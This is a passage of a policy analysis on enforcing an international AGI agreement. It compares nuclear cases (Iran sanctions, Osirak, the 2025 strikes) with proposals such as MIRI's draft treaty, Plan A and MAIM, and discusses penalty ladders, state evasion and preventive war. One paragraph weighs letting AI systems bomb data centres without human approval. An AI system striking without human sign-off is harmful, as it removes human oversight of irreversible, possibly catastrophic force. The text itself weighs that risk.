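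Pakistan found a different weakness in each of the American lines. The import rule was clear, but the president could waive it. The 5 percent limit was precise, but it carried no stated penalty, and Pakistan did not let inspectors check. Under the possession rule, officials could argue about whether a set of unassembled parts counted as a device. Only the test rule was beyond dispute, but Pakistan already had a bomb by the time it applied.

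Governments have disagreed about Iran in a similar way. Hymans and Gratias compare President Obama's red line, that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, with Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's, that it must not have the capability to make one. They argue that Netanyahu's position treats having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as essentially the same as having the bomb. The case for defending an early line depends on whether that is true. For AGI, the equivalent claim is that a state with enough undeclared chips is nearly as dangerous as a state with AGI. That would be reasonable if the state already had a strong model and skilled researchers, but much less so if it had to start from nothing.

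### How UN sanctions on Iran came back by default

The 2015 Iran deal prevented vetoes from blocking the return of UN sanctions. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any of the deal's participants could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. Sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but under this procedure its veto could only block the resolution to keep sanctions lifted.

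Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 and offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. To bring them back, one of the participants only had to declare that Iran was not keeping its promises, without proving that Iran had a bomb or had decided to build one.

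The procedure for restoring the sanctions took a month, but the Europeans started it six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019. By then Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's main enrichment plants. The Europeans acted when they did partly because their right to restore the sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025. An expiry date can therefore force a decision, but it also means that the timing depends on the deadline instead of the danger.

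The penalty did not bring Iran back into compliance either. Russia and China rejected the sanctions as legally void, and more than a year later Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites. American sanctions had cut off much of Iran's trade since 2018, so the UN measures had less left to restrict. The precedent is useful for an AGI project because the penalty applied by default. A suspect and its allies have much less power to obstruct a penalty when they need to win a vote to stop it than when a single veto is enough.

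### One suspected cluster under MIRI's draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed procedure for turning an alarm into a penalty. Its Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, makes the main decisions by consensus. If the United States thought it had found an undeclared cluster in China, any such decision about it would therefore need China's agreement.

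| Step | Deadline | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| China acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | China, by ignoring it |
| China explains the site | 5 days | China, by giving an evasive answer |
| The Council approves an inspection | None | Any Council member, including China |
| Both sides approve the inspectors | None | China or the United States |
| China opens the site | 24 hours after the Council's call | China, by refusing |
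| The Council finds a violation | None | Any Council member, including China |
| The Council calls for sanctions or requires China to give up hardware | None | Any Council member, including China |
| The United States takes "Protective Actions" | None | Nobody in advance |

If China cooperated, the whole process could take about three weeks, allowing five days for the explanation, a week for the Council, a day for access, and a week for the inspection and finding. The invented timeline allows three months to agree on an embargo, so every response margin would grow by a little over two months. The accuser would also have less to prove than in most legal cases, because the draft treats unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose. During the 24 hours before the inspection, officials from another member may search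 people and vehicles leaving the site.

But China could veto the inspection, the finding and the sanctions, and the United States could do the same if it were the suspect. A smaller country would need a permanent member of the Security Council to veto them on its behalf.

Members can get around this through Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member may take them if it has credible evidence and the action is necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The member must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and may not seize territory or change the government. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but a Council member that carried it out could veto any criticism of it.

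A member therefore needs the Council's consent to inspect a site but not to bomb it. Scher and colleagues want short deadlines so that members will wait for rulings before using force, and they say no agreement can stop a state from defending itself. They also think stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. Even so, letting a suspect block every peaceful step pushes the accuser towards force, or towards doing nothing if the suspect has nuclear weapons.

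A different voting rule would help. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes. On a council of two, nobody would be left to object, so any inspection one member requested of the other would go ahead. The superpowers may dislike giving each other access to sensitive sites on demand. The rule also had little practical effect in the chemical treaty's first 25 years, because no member requested such an inspection.

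The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would then be the main protection against abuse, but it is rather tight. In the earlier example, screening 1,000 sites produced about 22 alarms, which would exceed the limit if all the sites were in one country. With 100 suspicious sites and no way to rank them, inspectors would have a 20 percent chance of visiting a particular one in a given year. A defector could exploit this by putting up empty buildings that look suspicious. The Council can raise the limit, but only by consensus.

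### Matching the penalty to the evidence

The members could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance on a ladder of responses that starts with mild, reversible steps. The earlier calculation of how likely a violation must be gives a different threshold for each response. One possible ladder follows.

| Evidence | Response | How the state can end it |
|---|---|---|
| One unexplained sign, such as a strange order | Questions, with an answer due in 5 days | Give an explanation that inspectors can check |
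| No good answer, or two independent signs | Inspection within a week | Let inspectors confirm the explanation |
| Refused inspection, or chips missing from a register | Pause in chip deliveries; profit shares held back | Admit inspectors and account for the chips |
| Confirmed undeclared cluster, or a refusal lasting 30 days | Full embargo on AI trade; held-back profits forfeited | Put the cluster under monitoring |

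Each step would begin automatically at its deadline unless the other members voted to stop it, as with the sanctions on Iran. The accused would have no vote. The ladder excludes force because force is irreversible and so should never follow automatically from a missed deadline.

The pause in deliveries could be the most useful step, even though it is mild. In the invented timeline, a satellite analyst recognises the secret data centre in month 6. If the state refuses an inspection two weeks later, members can stop deliveries well before the chips are due in month 12. Each month the pause lasts beyond month 12 adds about a month to the breakout time, so members can argue about an embargo without using up their margin. If the state is innocent, it gets its chips late and the others can compensate it. The pause does not work against a state that makes its own chips or has already stockpiled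 them.

A pause alone is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, because a cheat that is caught loses little except the chips it was trying to misuse. The ladder therefore needs the forfeited profits and the embargo to penalize a failed attempt.

A defector could also stall at each step, answering every question on the last day and admitting inspectors just before the embargo. The full sequence takes about six weeks. Members can accept that delay when the violation is still a building site, but not once the state has AI that can do AI research. In the invented timeline, even a six-week decision would then come three and a half months too late. Members should therefore start at whichever step the evidence already justifies, not always at the lowest one.

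The state must also believe that compliance will end the penalty. Miller (2019) recommends that governments provide prompt and meaningful relief, for example by backing renewed trade with export credits, and that they specify which business is allowed again. Miller also advises governments to put nonproliferation ahead of their other disputes with the same country, because a state that stays under sanctions for unrelated reasons gains less by complying.

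Members would probably not apply the ladder equally. Documents on Reagan's policy show how easily another priority can override a limit, and Kaplow (2015) argues that states also judge the violator. In Kaplow's theory, a country's membership of related treaties reveals its preferences, which help other states estimate how likely enforcement is to succeed and how much harm the violation may do. A member with a long record of cooperation on AI might therefore get more time to explain a hidden cluster than a newcomer would. That is sensible if the record is informative, but it would also give a patient defector a reason to build a good one. Automatic deadlines limit how much extra time a trusted member can get.

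### Destroying a defector's data centres

The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on a far harsher penalty. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country to keep running. If China detected an American violation, it would destroy the American data centres and stop sending the messages, and the United States would do the same if it detected a Chinese violation. Each side would keep a smaller reserve of chips, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal.

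The plan puts the data centres near the rival so that the owner could not defend them. The owner is expected to wreck its own machines as it leaves, and both countries would then rely on their reserves without fighting a battle.

Forethought's greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other, but in Plan A the same fear would discourage the victim from punishing the defector. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. It would also fall further behind, because by 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States but only a tenth as much in reserve. The Americans might meanwhile have copied their best model elsewhere.

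A defector could quickly rebuild destroyed data centres with its chip factories and robots, so Plan A also lets the rival destroy the factories and robots. By the 2030s they could make up most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to destroying whole industries. A new president might also fear AI less than the one who signed the deal, and a few days of hesitation could be enough for the defector to win.

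Suppose a government values this industry at 100 and avoiding a catastrophe caused by runaway AI at 1,000. Destroying the industry is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points. A government that puts the total risk at 5 percent would rather race.

However, Forethought may understate how well an unlikely threat can deter. In the earlier example, a penalty of 700 needs only a one in ten chance of timely punishment to deter defection, and losing most of an economy could be at least that bad. A government might therefore not defect even if it thought its rival would probably back down. But the threat only works if the rival can detect the violation and strike within days, which Forethought also doubts.

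Forethought's suggested fixes include letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm would then destroy much of the world economy. If such a system had a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be about 11 percent.

The "continue" messages are a better candidate for automation. Withholding them for a week would stop the chips without damaging them, and the owner could resume work as soon as inspectors had cleared it. This penalty would take effect in hours, whereas an embargo takes months. It would fail if the defector had secretly disabled the locks, so inspectors would have to test the locks regularly by switching off chips.

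## How defectors and rivals react to early triggers

So far, the invented defector has followed the same timeline whatever rule the others adopt. A real government that knew which step would bring a penalty could stop just short of that step or hide it. If the others noticed anyway, it could hurry to finish before the penalty hurt. One of the other members might also attack instead of waiting months for an embargo to work.

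### Staying just below the line

When a limit is precise, a defector knows exactly how much it can do without crossing it. In September 2012 Netanyahu told the UN that Iran must not collect enough 20 percent enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran kept producing this uranium but converted part of it into oxide, so the stock it could quickly enrich further stayed below his limit. It also kept installing centrifuges, which the limit did not cover.

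An early trigger encourages states to build right up to the limit more than a late one does, but it also makes doing so less dangerous. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips and a state can install 10,000 a month. Building up to the limit before breaking out would save the state one month if the limit is 10,000 chips and eight months if it is 80,000.

Preparations that the rule does not cover are a bigger problem. If the rule covers only chips, a state could build a data center, connect the power and cooling, and wait to install the chips until it was ready to break out. The duty to report planned sites, discussed earlier, would close this gap.

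Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes a "salami slicing" problem, in which a state advances so gradually that no single step seems worth a confrontation. Rules about capability are very vulnerable to this. A limit on the number of chips is less vulnerable, because a state with 10,001 chips has exceeded a limit of 10,000 however slowly it got there. But a state could still gradually raise the limit itself by asking for a small increase every year.

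### Hiding

A government is more likely to hide a site if reporting it brings a penalty or an attack. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will conceal its strengths and weaknesses in AI, partly to avoid a clash before it is ready. An early trigger that punishes construction gives governments more reason to hide, while one that punishes only the failure to report gives them less, because owners who report their sites can build openly.

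Hiding a data centre can slow a defector down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that one buried deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. In the invented timeline, construction would take three to five years instead of one, and the breakout time from the start of construction would rise from 23 months to between 47 and 71. Even at the low end, the other states could take 39 months to find the site and still have eight months left for an embargo. However, the estimate is for a site buried to survive missiles. A state that only wanted to hide from satellites might use an old factory and finish much sooner.

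Innocent members may also want to hide their AI infrastructure. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening it so that a surprise attack can't destroy it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. This is sensible advice for rivals without an agreement, but a member that followed all of it would break a rule against undeclared clusters. Members could protect their infrastructure and still comply by equipping declared sites with spare power supplies and air defences, and by spreading their chips over several places that inspectors know about.

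### Hurrying to finish

A defector can speed up once it learns that the others have noticed, but an early trigger leaves enough time to respond even if it speeds up somewhat. Suppose the defector can cut its remaining time by a third by spending more money and running fewer safety tests. If the others spot the construction in month 6, the remaining 20 months shrink to about 13, and the margin falls from 12 months to five. If they notice only after power-on, in month 16, the remaining ten months shrink to less than seven, and the margin falls from two months to about minus one.

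The missing safety tests endanger everyone. Miles Brundage, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks competition is already making companies cut corners. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials afraid of losing a race would accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

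Whether a defector hurries also depends on what happens if it stops. Suppose, as before, that success is worth 100 and punishment leaves it with −60. If the others will punish it even after it stops, carrying on is better than stopping, however small its chance of success. If it can stop and rejoin on worse terms, worth 10 instead of 20, carrying on is better only if it thinks its chance of success is above about 44 percent. A government with an unfinished building is less likely to think its chances are that good than one whose system already does AI research.

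A defector is most likely to rush when the penalty is certain, months away and irreversible, as it can be during a long notice period.

### Why a rival might attack

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems about to happen. The usual explanation of preventive war begins with a puzzle from James Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Since war is costly, there is normally a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that nobody will be able to enforce a rising state's promise not to exploit its future strength once it has that strength.

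Robert Powell developed this argument in his 2006 paper *War as a Commitment Problem*. Fighting becomes likely if power is about to shift so far and so fast that no concession now can make up for later losses.

Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide something worth 1 this year and the same again next year. If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning both years' shares and loses 0.1 from the war itself, so fighting is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most everything this year, which is worth 1. By next year its chance of winning drops to 0.1, so fighting then would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and the rising state would not need to offer it anything. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, so the declining state attacks now. If its chance of winning next year were 0.3, waiting could be worth 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2, and it would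 not attack now.

An early trigger reveals the coming shift in power sooner. If the shift is two years away, the declining state has no reason to attack yet, because it can take this year's concessions and still fight next year. But next year it will have to choose between attacking and accepting the shift. The extra time therefore prevents a war only if the members use it to stop or reduce the shift, for example by monitoring the new cluster.

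In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider preventive war particularly plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. The defector could also be the attacker. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state that already has AGI might attack to preserve its lead. Burdette and Demelash also consider this possibility in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

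### What uncertainty adds

Fearon and Powell's argument works even if each side can see what the other is doing. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro consider a state that chooses whether to arm while its rival sees only imperfect signals. If the rival could see everything, the threat of attack would deter the state from arming and there would be no war. But the state is tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon when arming may go unnoticed. The rival knows this and may attack on weak evidence, sometimes hitting a state that is not arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

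Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe add the passage of time in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, a rival keeps revising its estimate of how far a weapons programme has got. It can wait while the weapon seems distant but is tempted to attack when it thinks the programme is close to success, so it may attack based on a wrong estimate.

These theories suggest that an early alarm is less likely to cause an attack than a late one. A building site may reveal what a state intends, but it also shows that the state still has a lot to do. But if the state already has a strong model, its rivals may take the site as a sign that it is nearly finished.

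But early triggers also go off more often. Suppose that over ten years a late trigger produces one alarm and an early trigger produces ten. If the late alarm has a 25 percent chance of leading a rival to attack, the early trigger is safer only if each of its alarms has less than about a 3 percent chance, roughly a ninth as much. The chance of at least one attack over the ten years is 18 percent if each early alarm carries a 2 percent risk, and 34 percent if each carries a 4 percent risk.

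Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. An early trigger that slowed a defector would prolong that period, which is a reason to combine early triggers with inspections that reduce the uncertainty.

### The dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will attack rival AI projects with or without a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would do this because the project threatens their survival if it succeeds and everyone's survival if the state loses control of its AI.

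Their ladder of sabotage starts with spying, then moves to covert damage to training runs, open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, and finally missile strikes on data centres. They argue that large data centres are much easier to attack than to defend, so the threat already exists. To make it safer, they want governments to explain the ladder to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They expect treaties without the threat of force to fail.

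The main objection is that nobody knows which early step would trigger punishment. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. They also doubt that threats of punishment are credible, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis considers one line Hendrycks has proposed, the point at which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. He thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. He also finds the argument for inspections circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage over a line they cannot monitor without them. He suggests drawing the line instead at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That would be a precursor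 trigger, although he would enforce it to prevent advanced AI altogether.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat may not deter even if the line is clear, because a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A government then has little to lose by continuing. Iklé saw the same weakness in purely restorative responses. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also quotes the earlier RAND paper's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for a danger point that neither can identify.

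Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) replies that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. For instance, no enemy has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified what would provoke a nuclear response. They expect automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. If that proves too optimistic, they would set earlier red lines with wider safety margins, supported by inspections.

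The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. A blackout is a single event, and an attacker knows it has caused one, but a state that adds chips every month may believe it is still within a vague limit. Ambiguity about the response is easier to defend than ambiguity about the limit, because a state can know it has broken the rule without knowing how severe the punishment will be.

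In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then sabotage American AI enough to cause at least six months' delay, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, but they show how a threat can be plausible at each stage and still too uncertain to rely on.

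Rivals may also show restraint. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first and then try to copy it and put it to better use. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment will seem like the last chance to act. If either is right, early triggers are also less necessary, since a gradual shift leaves more time to respond.

### How long strikes would delay a defector

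A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long military strikes would delay superintelligence. It starts from a forecast of American and Chinese computing power, removes some of the chips, and uses an AI Futures Project model of how computing power speeds up software research to calculate the delay for each country. It assumes that the attacked country keeps racing and pays for its planned data centres even if private investors withdraw.

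| Target | Effect on the date of superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of existing chips | Little delay |
| Advanced chip factories | Up to nearly ten times as much delay, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Both | Similar maximum delay, which lasts for later attack dates |
| Both, plus 90 percent of new chips every month | The longest delay |

None of the attacks considered would delay superintelligence by more than three years if launched in the last year before it. The broader estimate is a delay of one to five years, and the attacker would have to hit dozens of targets. The victim could also nearly cancel the effect of a combined attack on chips and factories by giving 90 percent of its surviving chips to its leading company.

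Destroying existing chips achieves so little because the stock grows quickly. Suppose a state's stock grows 2.5-fold a year and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. If new deliveries continue as planned, the state will have 64 percent of the chips it would otherwise have had after one year, and 86 percent after two. If other states instead stop all new deliveries and bomb nothing, it will have 40 percent of that total after one year and 16 percent after two. Within a year, a complete embargo would leave the state with fewer chips than the bombing would, as long as it cannot make its own.

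The results also show a problem with using force at an early trigger: an attack on chip factories gains the most time early on, when there is the least evidence of a violation. By the time the evidence is strong, the state has already installed most of the chips it needs. The model covers only attacks on computing power, so killing researchers, cutting the power supply or corrupting training runs might add to the delay. None of these would remove what the researchers have already learned and written down.

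### Osirak in 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israel used force to punish what this report calls an early step. Its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards and had not yet started up.

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor removed one route to plutonium, but Iraq then set up a secret programme to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said in 2003 that the nuclear programme grew from about 400 scientists and technicians and $400 million of investment before the raid to 7,000 people and $10 billion afterwards. These figures need caution because Hamza's later claims about Iraqi weapons proved unreliable. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the programme with Iraqi sources, also argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Iraq to start a determined secret effort, when it had previously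 been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm decision. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb, and inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Without the attack, it would have had a working reactor and perhaps a quicker route to plutonium. The war with Iran, which began in 1980, also gave Saddam Hussein a reason to spend more on weapons. The case therefore does not prove that the raid shortened Iraq's path to a bomb, but it does show that a state can respond to an early attack by investing more and switching to a method that inspectors are not watching.

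### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's far more advanced nuclear programme in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly the new one at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit that plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, but the IAEA has not been able to confirm its location.

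The attack also deprived outsiders of most of their information about Iran's uranium. The IAEA's last estimate of the stockpile dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In June 2026 the agency said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

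The two sides fought again in 2026. A memorandum to end that war called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive sanctions, though not end them permanently (Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). It opened 60 days of talks, but as the first round ended, Iran ruled out inspections at key bombed sites (Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026)). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026)). Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reports that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 percent, about the level used in weapons.

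The strikes almost certainly lengthened the time Iran would need to produce uranium on its former scale, but they also made it harder to notice if Iran tries to build a bomb with what it has left. If bombing adds a year to the breakout time but the loss of inspectors lengthens detection from one month to 14, the response margin shrinks by a month.

It is too early to say whether Iran will follow Iraq's example. Nobody has shown that it is secretly rebuilding, but outsiders missed much of Iraq's programme for years, so 17 months without clear evidence is not very reassuring.

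### How far the nuclear cases apply

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so their attackers did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. The United States and China, the states most likely to build AGI alone, both have nuclear weapons. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will not remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. Even a state with AGI could not be confident of destroying every submarine and mobile missile in a surprise attack, and it could not test such an attack beforehand.

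If Fearon is right, attacking a nuclear-armed defector is far more dangerous than bombing Osirak was, but there is less need for it. A state that loses the race would keep its nuclear deterrent, and the winner's advantage would be less decisive than the one much of the case for early triggers relies on. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects AGI to make its missiles useless may still attack.

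Physical damage would probably matter less for AI than it did for the nuclear programmes. Rebuilding a bombed enrichment plant takes roughly as many centrifuges as before, but better algorithms and chips would let a rebuilt data centre do the same work with less hardware. Data centres are easy to find and hit. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. But that war was already under way, so the attacks are weak evidence that a state would start a war over a data centre.

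The loss of inspectors is the part of the nuclear record most likely to be repeated under an AI agreement. Such an agreement relies on inspectors who know where the chips are, and a state that has just lost a data centre to missiles has a reason to hide the next one.

### Making an alarm less dangerous

The simplest precaution is to keep force out of the first response. A pause in chip deliveries slows the defector and gives an anxious rival an alternative to attacking. The members could promise not to use force during the agreed procedure, much as Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Keeping this promise for a few weeks would be easy if the alarm concerned a building site, but hard if the suspect already had AI that could do AI research. MIRI's draft allows Protective Actions without a prior vote partly for such emergencies.

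The members also need to explain the rule and the first penalty in advance. An honest government can then stay within the limit, and its rivals know that a violation will bring a response even if they don't start one themselves. Later penalties can be less definite, which keeps some of the ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja value. A precise limit encourages states to build right up to it, so the members should set it well below the size of a dangerous project.

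An accused member needs a way to return to compliance. A member that reports a hidden cluster before anyone asks could keep its membership and accept monitoring. If it reports the cluster only after an alarm, it could also lose some of its profits, so that nobody gains by waiting to see whether inspectors come. The terms must include some penalty for hiding, but they must always be better than what the member could expect if it continued to defect.

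The state must also believe that admitting to a site will not make it a target. Iran declared its Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day. The declaration probably did not cause the attack, since an operation of that size takes much more than a day to prepare. But a government considering whether to admit to a secret data centre will remember the order of events. The members should therefore promise not to attack any site that its owner has declared and opened to inspectors.
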